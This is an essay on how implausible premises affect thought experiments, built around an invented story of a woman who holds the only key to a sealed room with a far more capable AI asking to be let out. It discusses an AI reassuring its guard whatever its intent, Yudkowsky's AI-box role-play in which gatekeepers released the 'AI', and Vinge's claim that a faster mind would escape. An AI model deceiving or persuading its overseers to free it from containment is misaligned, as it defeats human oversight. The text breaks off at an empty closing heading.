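# Implausible premises in thought experiments about AI

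## What the premises of a thought experiment do

A thought experiment is an imagined case that someone uses to support, test or explain a claim. Examples include Schrödinger's cat and the trolley problem, in which a person can steer a runaway tram away from five people and onto one. Stuart, Fehige and Brown (2018), in *Thought Experiments*, trace the term in philosophy back to Hans Christian Ørsted in 1811, though philosophers paid it little attention until the 1980s and still have no agreed definition. Cooper (2005), in *Thought Experiments*, adapts a fairly tight definition from the philosopher Tamar Szabó Gendler, by which conducting a thought experiment means judging what would be true if an imaginary scenario were real.

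In the Chinese room, a well-known thought experiment about AI, the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers written questions in Chinese by looking up the symbols in a rulebook. People outside the room take him for a Chinese speaker. Searle concluded that a computer could run the right program and still understand nothing. More recently, Conitzer argued in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that people would find it hard to give sensible instructions to an AI far more intelligent than they are. The argument does not depend on ants directing human affairs, which nobody expects to happen.

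A premise is anything the reader has to take as true for the sake of the story, whether or not it could be true. One premise of the Chinese room is that a man with a rulebook could keep up a written conversation. In practice he could not, since the book would be enormous and each reply would take him far too long. The lesson is the claim about the real world or about a principle that someone draws from the story. Searle's lesson is about programs and understanding, and it isn't obvious whether the man's slowness bears on it.

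Cooper treats the premises of a thought experiment as "what if" questions, such as "What if there were no friction?" The reader changes one part of their picture of the world, works out what else would have to change with it, and tries to build a coherent model of the situation. A thought experiment differs from a daydream because the reader does this rigorously. Someone daydreaming about being prime minister can simply lengthen the university vacations, but in a thought experiment they would also have to shorten the courses, lengthen the degrees and find more money for each student.

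Only the relevant consequences of a premise count. Einstein once considered what he would see if he ran alongside a light beam. As Cooper points out, a real runner would be exhausted long before reaching the speed of light, and his shoes would burn up. Neither fact matters, because Einstein wanted to know about light.

How far a premise is from reality is a poor guide to how much it harms a thought experiment. Cooper thinks Bernard Williams's question about people who split like amoebae does fail. They might split down the middle, leaving each half with one arm and one leg and unable to stand, or each person might first grow a second head and a spare set of limbs. Nobody can work out which would happen, so nobody has a definite situation to judge. Einstein's case survives even though running at the speed of light is, if anything, more firmly impossible than splitting in two.

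### The locked-room story

The following made-up example, used from here on, is modelled on older stories in which an AI can reach the world only through one text channel and one guard.

A woman goes to sleep today and wakes several centuries later in a sealed room with an AI. It was built long after her time and is far more capable than any person she has ever met. While the door stays shut, no person, object or signal can enter or leave. She cannot open up the machine, run tests on it or ask anyone about it; she can only talk with it. The AI asks her to let it out. She holds the only key, and she alone decides whether to free it.

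The best known of the older stories is probably a role-play that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky ran in 2002. The Spectator's *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence* reports that a person played the AI over an online chat program, and that at least two of the human gatekeepers let it out.

Four assumptions hold the locked-room story together:

- Isolation: nothing gets into the room or out of it.
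- Communication: talk is the only contact between the woman and the AI.
- Control of access: one person holds the only key.
- A visitor from the present: the woman knows nothing of the years between her own time and the AI's.

People could draw quite different lessons from this. Three of them will recur:

- Nobody can safely judge a more capable mind by talking to it.
- It is wrong to keep a thinking being locked up.
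- People should keep advanced AI sealed.

The claim about judging depends on the conversation, in which the woman wants to know whether the AI means well. The AI would say reassuring things whether it meant well or meant harm, and a far more capable mind would know better than she does which words reassure a person like her. So her evidence looks the same in both cases. If that is right, neither talking longer nor being clever by the standards of her own time would help her tell which kind of AI it is. This claim is about what someone can find out, and doesn't by itself settle what she should do.

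The claim about captivity does not depend on any of that. It starts from the situation of the AI, which thinks, has asked to leave, and has done nothing wrong as far as the story goes. Most people would call it wrong to imprison a human being in that situation. A reader who sees no morally important difference between the human being and the AI will say the same about the AI. The lesson is a moral principle, and the room makes an instance of it vivid.

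The recommendation to keep advanced AI sealed depends on more than either of these. It relies on the claim that the woman cannot tell a safe AI from a dangerous one, and adds that letting out a dangerous one would be an irreversible disaster, while keeping a safe one in would do comparatively little harm. It also needs a reason to apply her one decision in one room to what laboratories and governments should do with real systems. And it conflicts with the claim about captivity, whose moral principle favors opening the door. Readers who grant the story the same premises can therefore disagree about whether to let the AI out.

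### Ways of being implausible

Almost nothing in the locked-room story will happen, but objecting to it on that ground conflates several kinds of implausibility. Cooper distinguishes scenarios that contradict themselves, scenarios that only break physical laws, and scenarios that people could stage but have good reason not to, because staging them would be cruel or far too expensive. Slightly finer distinctions are useful for stories about AI.

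A contradictory premise cannot be true under any laws of nature. An example is a scenario in which an AI always correctly announces what its guard will do next, and the guard always listens to the announcement and then does the opposite. Each description is coherent on its own, but whatever the guard does, one of them is false. Such contradictions can be hard to see, and Cooper warns that a thought experimenter may believe she has a consistent model when she has none.

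Other premises are coherent but break the laws of nature. An AI that thinks forever in a room that no energy can enter would be an example, since computers use energy and give off heat. Isolation becomes such a premise if a reader takes it completely literally and lets the conversation run for years. This seems similar to Einstein's running shoes. A reader can assume the AI has a battery that lasts for years and carry on, because none of the three lessons depends on how the AI is powered.

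Other premises describe things that nobody can do today but that no known law of nature forbids. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) asks readers to imagine being locked in their homes, with only limited data access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. He has little doubt that over some years of their own time they would find a way to escape. Nobody can yet speed up a human mind that much. Premises of this kind can become true. When Yudkowsky ran his role-play, a human had to play the AI because, as The Spectator notes, nobody could yet have a real conversation with a machine. An AI that talks fluently with its guard, which was a fantastic premise in 2002, is now an ordinary one.

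A premise may also be merely unlikely. Suppose all the trained guards at a laboratory fall ill on the same night and leave a cleaner in charge of the AI. Given enough laboratories and enough nights, something like this might well happen.

Finally, some premises describe things that people could easily do but would have no reason to do. Suppose the engineers who built the AI can call on any specialist alive, but the only guard they choose is a woman who has slept through the whole history of their field. Unlike bad luck, a choice like this needs an explanation, and readers will tend to supply one. They may decide that the engineers are testing her, or that the engineers want the AI to get out and need someone to blame. A reader who settles on one of these explanations is thinking about a different story.

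The way a story is told can change what kind of implausible premise it has. The woman reaches the AI's century by sleeping, which is infeasible today. If the AI had instead travelled back to meet her, the premise would probably have been against the laws of nature. The conversation in the room could be the same word for word in both versions, so it is hard to see how any of the three lessons could hold in one and fail in the other.

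### Internal and external validity

A distinction from experiments on real people helps to explain what a false premise damages. *How to use imaginary cases in normative theory* (Dowding 2022) illustrates it with an experiment on hair colour. Researchers give subjects an election address by a candidate in a fictional election, together with the candidate's photograph. They digitally alter the hair colour in the photograph, keep everything else the same, and ask the subjects how likely they would be to vote for the candidate. Suppose hair colour has a small but statistically significant effect.

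If the retouched photographs also looked blurred or artificial, the subjects may have responded differently because of that rather than because of hair colour. Social scientists call this a problem of internal validity and call the blurring a confounding factor.

Suppose the researchers did everything properly and hair colour did produce the difference. Dowding says the result may still imply nothing about a candidate in an actual election. Real voters see candidates through other media, where hair colour may not come across in the same way. Hair might matter only to someone who has just one other piece of information, and many further influences could outweigh its effect. These are problems of external validity, which an experiment can have even if nothing went wrong in the laboratory.

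Both ideas also apply to thought experiments. A thought experiment has internal validity to the extent that a reader's judgement about the imagined case is reliable and can be attributed to the feature being tested. It has external validity to the extent that a correct judgement about the imagined case also holds for other cases, including real ones.

Dowding thinks fantastic stories do badly on both counts because they leave too much unsaid, so readers fill the gaps differently and nobody can be sure what they are reacting to. The locked-room story, for example, leaves open whether the woman has to stay in the room with the AI if she refuses to let it out. A reader who assumes she does may want to open the door for her sake, and then mistake that feeling for sympathy with the AI or for a sign of how persuasive it is. Giving her a separate way out would easily fix this, but someone has to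 notice the gap first.

Dowding goes further, claiming that the more fantastic a story is, the worse its internal validity becomes. That seems too strong as a general rule. Einstein's story of chasing a light beam is as fantastic as anything in the literature, but it has few gaps that matter, because physics supplies explicit laws for working out what the runner would see. Cooper thinks readers go wrong more easily when they have to rely on laws they could not state. On that view, the locked room is a problem mainly because nobody has laws for how a far more capable mind would talk to a frightened stranger, and less because it is set in the future. Readers have to extrapolate from clever people they have known.

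As for external validity, even if a reader is right that the woman cannot tell whether the AI means well, it doesn't follow that a team of engineers with records of the AI's past behaviour, instruments for examining its workings and colleagues to argue with could not tell. Dowding warns more generally that elements of a fantastic case may combine differently in the actual world.

But a false premise need not undermine every lesson of a thought experiment. The woman in this story doesn't know what happened in the years between her time and the AI's. No laboratory would choose a guard like her, and an engineer from the AI's own time might know a question that would expose a liar. So the premise could matter a good deal to the claim that nobody can safely judge a more capable mind by talking to it. It seems unlikely to affect the claim that it is wrong to keep a thinking being locked up, since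 a prisoner's right to leave doesn't ordinarily depend on how much history the guard knows. Judging whether the story as a whole is realistic would miss this difference, so it is more useful to ask which false premises affect which lessons.

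## The case for accepting unrealistic premises

Some philosophers see no need to sort false premises into harmless and harmful ones. Conceivabilists hold that people may test a principle on any case they can coherently conceive, however far it is from anything that could happen. The term appears in Improbable Research's *Conceivabilism, inconceivabilism and someone with 200 arms and legs* (2015), a short piece on philosophers' strange inventions, such as human bodies with extra eyes in their shoulders. Some of its examples come from Elster's *How Outlandish Can Imaginary Cases Be?* (2011), on how far such inventions may go. A conceivabilist would reject the locked-room story only if it contained a contradiction, not because nobody will ever wake up beside an AI from the future.

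### Testing principles on impossible cases

The best argument for this view starts from what a moral principle claims. A principle of the form "it is always wrong to do X" covers every case of X, including cases that will never occur, so a single case in which doing X is clearly right would show that the principle is false as stated. The argument runs:

1. If the principle is true, this act would be wrong in this case.
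2. The act would not be wrong in this case.
3. So the principle is false.

Neither premise of this argument implies that the case has happened or ever will, so someone who answers "but that's impossible" hasn't denied either one. They could restrict the principle to cases that actually occur, but then they have given up the universal principle and should explain why the restriction is justified.

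Parfit relies heavily on impossible cases in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He calls a case deeply impossible if it would break the laws of nature, including the laws of human nature, and merely technically impossible otherwise. His best known example concerns the principle that, other things being equal, the best outcome is the one with the greatest total quantity of whatever makes life worth living. Suppose ten billion people have lives worth 100 illustrative units each, for a total of one trillion. If a life barely worth living is worth one unit, two trillion people with such lives have twice the total, so by this principle that outcome is better. Parfit finds this very hard to accept and calls it the Repugnant Conclusion.

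Nobody will ever have to choose between those two populations, so some people say the conclusion can be ignored. Parfit answers that the choice is only technically impossible, since a few extra assumptions about resources would make it possible. He also thinks readers can imagine it well enough, because they know what a life barely worth living would be like and only have to suppose that there are very many such lives. That last step may be harder than he suggests, because many people have little feeling for the difference between a billion and a trillion, and what the principle implies depends on that difference.

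Parfit is more cautious about the philosopher Robert Nozick's Utility Monster, an imaginary being that gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. Act utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the most utility, so it seems to require everyone to give up everything for the Monster. In a world of billions of starving people, Parfit says, this would be true only if the Monster's life were millions of times better than that of anyone we know. He doubts that anyone can imagine such a life, even dimly, and thinks this weakens the example. But he maintains that "even a deep impossibility may provide a partial test for our moral principles."

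The word "partial" is important. The first premise is secure, because it is clear enough what act utilitarianism implies about the Monster. The second premise depends on the reader's judgement about a being they can't picture. An impossible case therefore refutes a principle only as firmly as people can trust their judgement of the case. Parfit also accepts that impossibility may make a thought experiment irrelevant, depending on the question, so he doesn't go as far as a thorough conceivabilist would.

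In the locked-room story, this argument applies most directly to the claim that it is wrong to keep a thinking being locked up. If that is a universal principle, the woman should open the door whatever the danger. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the AI would kill everyone outside. Most people would say she should keep the door shut, and if they are right, the principle needs an exception for serious danger. Someone who wants to keep the principle without exceptions can't dismiss this case by pointing out that the room will never exist.

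The claim that nobody can safely judge a more capable mind by talking to it is different, because it is about what people can actually do. A story in which a magic ring reveals to the woman whether the AI is lying would not refute it, just as a story about a flying pig doesn't refute the claim that pigs can't fly. So the argument from universality supports using impossible cases against moral principles, but not against factual claims, however general.

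### Removing side issues

Unrealistic cases can also separate things that occur together in ordinary life. In one of Parfit's stories, a scanner on Earth records every detail of his body and brain, and a machine on Mars builds an exact replica. Normally the scanner destroys the original. In the Branch-Line Case, the scanner leaves him alive but damages his heart, so he will die within days while his replica lives another forty years.

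In actual lives, being the same person as someone almost always goes together with being psychologically continuous with them, through overlapping chains of memories, intentions and traits. This makes it hard to tell which relation people care about. In Parfit's Branch-Line Case, the replica is psychologically continuous with the original person but seems to be someone else. Parfit concludes that having a replica is about as good as ordinary survival. A reader who thinks the replica would be no comfort at all disagrees with him about which relation matters, and might never have discovered this without the story.

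The philosopher W. V. Quine worried that this use of science fiction assumes that our words have more meaning than our past needs have given them. Parfit replies that the criticism might be fair if people had no reactions to such cases, but most people react strongly, and their reactions express beliefs about themselves rather than about words. The cases therefore reveal what people believe, though not whether those beliefs are true, and Parfit goes on to argue that some of them are false.

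Parfit also uses false premises to keep a question simple. When he compares populations of different sizes, he assumes that nobody within a population is worse off than anyone else. He admits that this would never be true, but says it can't distort the reasoning on his question, which is about numbers of people and quality of life. The same assumption wouldn't work for someone asking whether inequality is unjust.

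Defenders of unrealistic thought experiments often compare them to the frictionless plane in physics. No such plane exists, but leaving out friction lets a student see how gravity and the slope affect a sliding block. Defenders say that unrealistic cases similarly leave out complications so that we can see how particular considerations affect our moral judgments.

### Galileo's falling bodies

Galileo's argument about falling bodies shows how a false premise can lead to a sound result. He wanted to refute the view, associated with Aristotle, that heavier bodies naturally fall faster.

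Suppose that heavier objects fall faster, as the old view holds, and that a heavy stone falls at a speed of eight and a light stone at a speed of four. If the two are tied together, the slower light stone should hold the heavy one back, so the pair should fall slower than eight. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone alone, so it should also fall faster than eight, which is a contradiction.

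Assuming that heavier bodies fall more slowly also leads to a contradiction. If the heavy stone falls at four and the light one at eight, the two joined together should fall faster than four, because the light stone pulls the heavy one along, but also slower than four, because the pair weighs more than the heavy stone alone. So if only weight could affect speed, all bodies must fall equally fast.

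Galileo's argument assumes that heavier bodies fall faster in order to refute that claim. It also assumes, unrealistically, that there is no air. Air would spoil the argument because speed in air depends on shape as well as weight. A parachute weighs less than the person wearing it and slows them down, even though the two together weigh more than the person alone, and there is no contradiction in that. The string in Galileo's argument might snap in a real drop, but this doesn't affect the argument.

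Philosophers disagree about why arguments like this work. Sartori (2023) reports in *Putting the ‘Experiment’ back into the ‘Thought Experiment’* that the philosopher of science John Norton thinks thought experiments are ordinary arguments in picturesque form, which fail if they have a false premise or a faulty inference. Another philosopher, El Skaf, thinks their main purpose is to expose inconsistencies, and that Galileo's exposes one within a single theory. El Skaf's account easily explains why the false premise does no harm, since it belongs to the theory being tested. Sartori doubts that this account fits every case, because some famous thought experiments in physics don't depend on a contradiction.

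In Galileo's thought experiment about falling stones, Aristotle's theory supplies both of the conflicting predictions, so the reader doesn't have to guess how the stones would fall. In the Repugnant Conclusion, the principle being tested supplies one verdict and the reader has to supply the other. Galileo's case shows that a false premise need not spoil a conclusion, but a moral case also needs a trustworthy reaction to a situation nobody has been in.

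### Arguments about refusing the premises

Plainer versions of the case for accepting premises come from LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. Its *Hypotheticals* index of posts begins with Scott Alexander's *The Least Convenient Possible World* (2009). Alexander describes a surgeon who could kill a healthy traveller and use his organs to save several dying patients. Someone objects that the organs would probably be a genetic mismatch. Alexander agrees, but thinks the objection misses a chance to learn something about morality. He asks the objector to imagine a world where everyone is compatible, and then to say what the surgeon should do.

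He thinks people often raise such details to avoid a conclusion they dislike, without noticing that they are doing so. If someone would still refuse to kill the traveller after learning that the organs matched, the mismatch was never their main reason. They may believe that nobody should kill an innocent person to save others, and it would be better for them to say so and defend that belief.

Some commenters thought objections could be more useful than this. One suggested that the patients draw lots among themselves, so that the loser's organs save the rest. Another ruled this out by supposing that only the traveller was compatible. But the suggestion had already shown a relevant difference in consent, since the patients would be agreeing to the risk and the traveller never did. Another commenter feared that constantly reasoning about the least convenient world trains people to stop looking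 for creative solutions in the real one.

TimS (2012), in *Please Don't Fight the Hypothetical*, takes an example from criminal law. Under the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, someone causes a result knowingly only if they are aware that it is practically certain to follow. Bob sets fire to a house with Charlie inside and throws salt over his shoulder, sincerely believing that this will keep everyone in the house safe. Charlie dies. Under that definition, Bob did not kill him knowingly. Objecting that no jury would believe Bob changes the subject from the meaning of "knowingly" to proof at trial, even though the objection is probably right. Answering the trolley problem by saying you would call the police also changes the subject.

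A commenter answered that objecting to a premise can bring the discussion back to its subject. On this view, ethics is about what is right, and if a case is so strange that people's intuitions about it are worthless, insisting on those intuitions is the real digression. Others complained about questions with the answer built in. One had refused to say whether a society would be good if a few people held all the power but nobody suffered injustice, because he thought such concentrated power produces injustice. Another had taken a quiz in which he was supposed to be certain that killing a fireman was the only way to give five trapped children a soft landing. He doubted that he could ever be even one per cent confident in such a plan. TimS endorsed dodging loaded questions and added a note to his post saying that his thesis was "notice and justify changing the subject", not "don't change the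 subject", which is a much weaker demand than the one in his title.

Such cases may also not be worth anyone's time. A blogger at Econlib (2014) imagines asking people where they would buy steaks if they could only use shops whose names begin with Q. Working out an answer takes the same effort however unlikely the situation is, but the expected benefit shrinks with its probability, so ignoring the question is usually prudent. The blogger admits that this is awkward for someone who often proposes unlikely hypotheticals.

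Chris Leong's *Hypotheticals: The Direct Application Fallacy* (2018) describes the mistake of dismissing a case because it can't occur, as though the only reason to discuss it were to plan for it. Students, for example, practise on falling objects without air resistance because the full problem would be too hard for them. An impossible value can also reveal a fault that affects possible ones. Leong gives the formula *y* = 10/(*x*(*x* − 5)), where *x* is a number of people and is always at least one. The formula fails at *x* = 0, which never happens. Someone who dismisses that failure may not notice that it comes from dividing by zero, which also happens when there are five people.

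Leong's analogy works when both cases have the same fault, and his critics doubted that they always do. Leong had defended moral problems that stipulate "no one will ever know" on the grounds that they avoid long arguments about psychology and sociology. One commenter asked what would be left if morality consisted only of psychology and sociology. Another said that unrealistic cases often assume that details don't matter when he thinks they do. Leong suggests asking "How are you going to tie it back to reality?" instead of complaining that "this is unrealistic." On this point, he and his critics disagree less than they seem to. PhilGoetz (2009) had already said in *A note on hypotheticals* that a solution to an imaginary problem is useful only if it still solves the original problem when mapped back.

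A reader of the locked-room story might say, "I would call a colleague." If the question is whether talk alone can justify trusting the AI, this reply avoids it. The reader has probably assumed that talk isn't enough, and should say so and explain why. If someone is using the story to argue that laboratories should keep advanced AI sealed, the reply is fair, because people in laboratories can call colleagues.

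### Putting the omitted facts back

The main objection is that storytellers simplify as physicists do, but have no equations to show how much error this introduces. A block on a frictionless slope of 30 degrees accelerates at about 4.9 metres per second squared. With friction, the acceleration is *g*(sin *θ* − *μ* cos *θ*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *θ* is the angle of the slope and *μ* is the coefficient of friction. If *μ* is 0.1, the acceleration falls to about 4.05. The physicist therefore knows that ignoring friction gives too high an answer, and by how much. She also knows to abandon the frictionless model if *μ* is above about 0.58, because a block at rest on this slope then won't slide at all.

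Nobody has a formula like this for the locked room. The story leaves out colleagues, records of the AI's behaviour and the chance to wait a week before deciding, and its author usually can't say how much any of these would change the woman's situation. They might make her slightly more confident or turn a hopeless judgement into a routine one.

This objection is weak when the aim is to refute a universal moral principle, because one clear counterexample is enough, however far it is from ordinary life. The objection is much more serious when someone wants to apply a lesson from the story to real decisions.

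A conceivabilist can reply that the omitted facts can be added one at a time. One could start with the bare room, give the woman a colleague, and see whether the answer changes, then take the colleague away and give her the records. A commenter on Alexander's post similarly recommended asking what would have to change before someone reversed their decision, and then varying the factors one by one. This is good advice because it can show which omissions matter even when nobody can quantify them, and because the storyteller has to commit to an answer for each version.

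But adding omitted facts one at a time works reliably only if the facts act separately. If the woman gets a colleague who can also only talk to the AI, that may not help, since the AI can reassure two people as easily as one. A complete record of the AI's past behaviour doesn't help her either if it is in a technical notation she can't read. These two tests would suggest that neither fact matters, yet a colleague who can read the notation might find the lie in an afternoon. Testing every combination would solve this problem, but ten omitted facts, each either present or absent, make 1,024 versions of the story. The reader also couldn't check each judgment by experiment, as a physicist can by sliding a real block.

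## The case for requiring realistic premises

Realists about cases hold that people may use only cases that could plausibly occur in our world. The cases can be invented. A realist would accept a made-up story about a night guard who gets a persuasive message from the AI she is watching, since something like that could happen this year. But a strict realist would reject a story about a woman who sleeps for centuries and wakes up beside an AI, whatever it was meant to prove.

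### Relevance and reliability

Elster examines two arguments for requiring realistic premises. The first is that people need moral principles to guide them in this world, so it doesn't matter what a principle would imply in another one, just as it doesn't matter whether a bridge designed for Earth would collapse on Jupiter.

The argument for requiring realistic premises is convincing for rules that depend on facts. A rule against reading other people's letters would be pointless if everyone could read minds, but that is no reason to start opening letters in our world. The recommendation to keep advanced AI sealed also depends on facts. Sealing an AI would be pointless in a world where no AI could lie or do harm, but laboratories in our world could ignore that conclusion.

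The argument is much weaker against universal principles, for the reason conceivabilists give. Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any pleasant experience they wanted, to challenge the view that only pleasure is valuable in itself. Someone who holds that view can't save it by replying that no such machine exists.

The second argument is that people may judge unrealistic cases badly because they learned to make moral judgements by dealing with ordinary people in ordinary situations. Someone who learned to catch on Earth would probably misjudge the first ball thrown to them on the Moon. They would adjust after a few throws because they could see where the ball went, but a reader who misjudges a fantastic moral case gets no such correction.

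In *Moral Thought-Experiments, Intuitions, and Heuristics*, Klampfer (2018) suggests that quick moral judgements come from rules of thumb, and that these probably misfire in typical thought experiments. For example, a real plan to save several people by killing one would nearly always carry a serious risk that the victim would die for nothing, so recoiling from such plans is a good habit. Readers who are told that the plan is certain to work can't drop the habit on request, and may still be condemning the plan for a risk that the story has removed.

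Klampfer also compares thought experiments with opinion polls. When a pollster asks whether torturing a suspected terrorist could be justified, everyone treats the answers as opinions. Klampfer asks why readers should treat their answers as evidence about the morality of torture when a philosopher poses the same question in a story about a ticking bomb. This is a good question, but it does little to support requiring realistic premises, because a pollster could ask about a realistic case too. If the answers are only opinions, then answers to realistic thought experiments aren't evidence either.

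According to Jackson (2016), in *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases*, Elster limits the role in moral argument of cases that are conceivable but impossible in our world, but does not ban them. His reason is that such cases won't have the same morally relevant features as the situations people actually face.

### The argument from missing detail

The best-known realist is probably the philosopher Kathleen Wilkes, who in *Real People* (1988) attacked the use of science fiction in debates about personal identity. *Thought Experiments in Personal Identity* (2017) explains her reasoning. Wilkes thinks a thought experiment should follow the rules of a real one, in which the experimenter changes one thing and keeps everything else as it is in our world. If a story changes only someone's psychological continuity, and readers then stop regarding them as the same person, the change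 in continuity must be responsible.

Wilkes complains that philosophers hardly ever describe the rest of the world in their stories. They might imagine that people can split in two, for example, without explaining what would happen to a university whose student body could double every few days. Readers fill such gaps differently, as they do with a novel, and this threatens the thought experiment's internal validity. Wilkes treats disagreement among readers as a symptom of these gaps, because readers who disagree may be judging different cases. Other critics had taken such disagreement as a reason to give up thought experiments.

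Simon Beck, one of Wilkes's opponents, thought such details matter only to someone who wants to know how the inhabitants of the imaginary world use the word "person". The 2017 article argues instead that Wilkes meant that an undescribed change in society or in people's bodies could be a confounding factor.

Wilkes also presents a dilemma about stories in which people split. If readers imagine the story in the world as it is, biology rules it out. If they change the biology, they have to change much else, because biological facts depend on one another, and the resulting creatures may not be human. In that case, Wilkes thinks, nobody knows what to say about them. She would allow only thought experiments that don't contradict current scientific theories, and she advises philosophers of personal identity to use real scientific cases instead. Furman, in *What Use Are Real-World Cases for Philosophers?*,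 also defends real cases, but as an addition to invented ones. She warns that authors who strip out distractions may accidentally remove something relevant.

Judith Jarvis Thomson's people-seeds example, from her 1971 article *A Defense of Abortion*, shows how much a reader may have to add to a thought experiment. In the example, seeds that grow into people drift through the air like pollen. You don't want children, so you cover your windows with the best screens you can buy, but one has a defect, and a seed gets in and takes root in your carpet. Thomson thinks the growing person has no right to use your house. She wants readers to conclude that a woman who becomes pregnant despite taking precautions need not let the foetus use her body.

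But readers have to guess what these people are like before they are fully grown. One reader may picture something like a houseplant, which takes up a corner of the room for a few months and feels nothing. Another may picture a small child, awake and rooted to the floor. The second reader could refuse to pull it up and still agree with the first about what anyone owes a houseplant. It also matters whether people in this world have any other way of reproducing. If they don't, you would have grown from a seed in somebody's house yourself, and you may feel differently about removing seedlings from yours.

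*On Thought Experiments*, a post on the blog Thing of Things, criticizes this story for being hard to imagine and adds that plants don't even grow on carpet. The carpet problem seems harmless, since readers can suppose that these plants do, just as they suppose that Einstein could run beside a light beam. The missing details about the seedlings are more serious because they affect what the householder owes.

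The locked-room story also leaves out who built the room and what the AI has done before. One reader may imagine that the AI ran hospitals for a century until a frightened government shut it away. Another may reason that nobody builds a perfectly sealed room for something harmless, and conclude that the AI probably did something terrible. This inference is reasonable, since locked doors in our world usually have a reason. The first reader will probably say that the woman should let the AI out and the second that she shouldn't, even though they may agree completely about when it is wrong to keep a thinking being locked up.

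But a strange story can avoid such gaps. The philosopher Marya Schechtman imagines a future in which a toxin destroys people's livers, then their other organs, and finally everything except the cerebrum. Doctors learn to clone each part as it fails. Eventually they move the cerebrum into a cloned body, and the patient returns to the same family and job. No surgeon can do this, but the 2017 article praises the story because its society is much like ours and each step follows from the one before.

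In Schechtman's second version, the hospital also keeps the old body alive in a vegetative state, although everyone regards it as a discarded husk. This version is barely further from reality than the first, and other parts of the story are less feasible. It is worse because nobody can see why a hospital would do this, so readers start to wonder whether the people in the story are rational.

Not every gap matters. In *In Defense of the Trolley Method*, Stoner and Swartwood (2025) make fun of the demand for detail by turning the surgeon in the organ transplant case into Sara, a divorced mother of two with large student loans and a difficult relationship with her parents. None of this affects whether she should murder a bystander. They do accept that a case can have too little detail, and one sign of this in their own classrooms is that students sometimes fill the gaps in one another's cases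 with details that reverse the intended verdict. By this test, a story about whether an AI deserves to be free has to include the AI's history, because readers could fill that gap with details that change their verdict.

### Features that count differently in combination

Filling the gaps would not satisfy Jonathan Dancy, a philosopher who holds that morality has few or no true universal principles. He thinks a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may be irrelevant in another, or even count against it. Having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but not if you discover that they stole it. Having few other people around is sometimes a good reason to visit a place and sometimes a good reason to stay away.

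If Dancy is right, a correct verdict about an imaginary case doesn't simply carry over to a real one. One of his examples is the dispute over the Elgin Marbles, the Parthenon sculptures now in Britain. Suppose a dishonest trustee sells a collector part of an orphan's estate for too little and keeps the money. The collector ought to give the property back when the orphan grows up. Someone might conclude from this that Britain ought to return the Marbles to Greece.

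As Jackson explains, Dancy sees two problems for anyone who draws a principle from the orphan's case and applies it to the Marbles. The story is only a sketch, so the real dispute may have some further feature that changes how the shared features count. To rule this out, someone would have to know that the real dispute has the same morally relevant features as the story and no others. But then they would already know which features of the real dispute matter morally and would not need the story.

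Dancy's *The Role of Imaginary Cases in Ethics* (1985) concludes that a story can show only the importance a feature can have, and may have in the real case. Dancy compares a stock of such lessons to a checklist that helps people avoid overlooking something. Jackson thinks people can learn more from a story. In the Bible, King David takes another man's wife and arranges the man's death. The prophet Nathan then tells him about a rich man who took a poor man's only lamb. David condemns the rich man, then repents when Nathan says that David is that man. The story made David see his own conduct differently. It can't merely have reminded him of his own power and his victim's weakness, because he already knew about them.

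Dancy's point changes how the AI's record counts in the locked-room story. A human prisoner who has harmed nobody for ten years has a good claim to be let out, partly because a dangerous person would probably have hurt someone in that time. Suppose the AI has also harmed nobody for ten years, but was alone in the sealed room throughout. It had no opportunity to harm anyone, so its record shows very little about its character or how it would behave outside.

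None of this is unique to unrealistic stories. Dancy's warning also applies to stories about ordinary things, such as borrowed books and dishonest trustees. Those who require realistic premises can say only that an impossible case is likely to differ from the real one in more ways than a realistic case would. Joseph Spino, replying to Elster, holds that impossibility should worry us only when it signals a morally relevant difference. He adds that if the imaginary case is easier to judge than the real one, that may itself indicate such a difference.

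### Fictional evidence

Yudkowsky makes a different complaint in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. When he tried to talk about advanced AI, people would bring up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* more than half the time. They knew the films were fiction, but they answered him as if the events in them had happened on another planet much like Earth, and the only question was whether they would happen here too.

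Authors choose events that make a good story. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct without warning. Such an extinction may be much more probable than human heroes defeating an army of robots, but it would be less fun to watch. A viewer who treats films about robot armies as evidence of what would happen will greatly overestimate how often the heroes win.

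An author also has to pick one outcome, whereas a forecaster would give probabilities for several. Yudkowsky shows why with a few lines of a story that keeps the probabilities in. Its hero boards an alien spacecraft with the only weapon that works against the Space Monsters, which has a 30 per cent chance of being a titanium sword, a 20 per cent chance of being a crowbar, a 45 per cent chance of being a black discus and a 5 per cent chance of being something else. Nobody would read a whole novel written this way, so the author picks the sword, and that is what readers remember.

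Each uncertain detail added to a scenario makes the whole less likely. Suppose a story about an AI escaping includes five such details, each with an 80 per cent chance of being right given the earlier ones. The probability that all five are right is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so the escape probably wouldn't happen that way, even though each step was likely.

Yudkowsky thinks most of the work in forecasting is finding the possibilities worth considering. He compares asking whether AI will put people into capsules, as in *The Matrix*, to picking one possibility out of 2¹⁰⁰. Each bit of evidence can halve the number of possibilities still open, so narrowing them to four would take 98 bits, and choosing among those four would take only two more. Someone who starts the discussion with the film has skipped the work of gathering the first 98 bits.

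Yudkowsky caught himself making a similar mistake. Someone had cited a character in one of Vinge's novels as a sign that connecting brains to computers wouldn't make people much more intelligent. Yudkowsky answered indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, and then realised that he was arguing about a fictional character's injuries.

Yudkowsky can write parables about AI, as he does in *That Alien Message*, without being inconsistent about what counts as evidence. An author can use a story to explain an argument that readers could also follow without it. Readers can then check each step against what they know about the world, but they shouldn't count the story's ending as an observation. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, similarly advises readers to treat films about AI as illustrations rather than arguments.

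But Yudkowsky also warns that a vivid story determines which questions people ask, and that borrowed fictions can stop them from using their own imaginations. This applies to good parables as well as bad films. Someone who first encounters the subject through a story about a locked room will tend to ask whether the door should open, and may never ask why there is only one door. Yudkowsky's 2002 role-play is a partial exception to the warning about evidence, since real people did decide to let the "AI" out, though this is evidence about how people respond to another person at a keyboard.

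### The exchange between Davis and Suzuki

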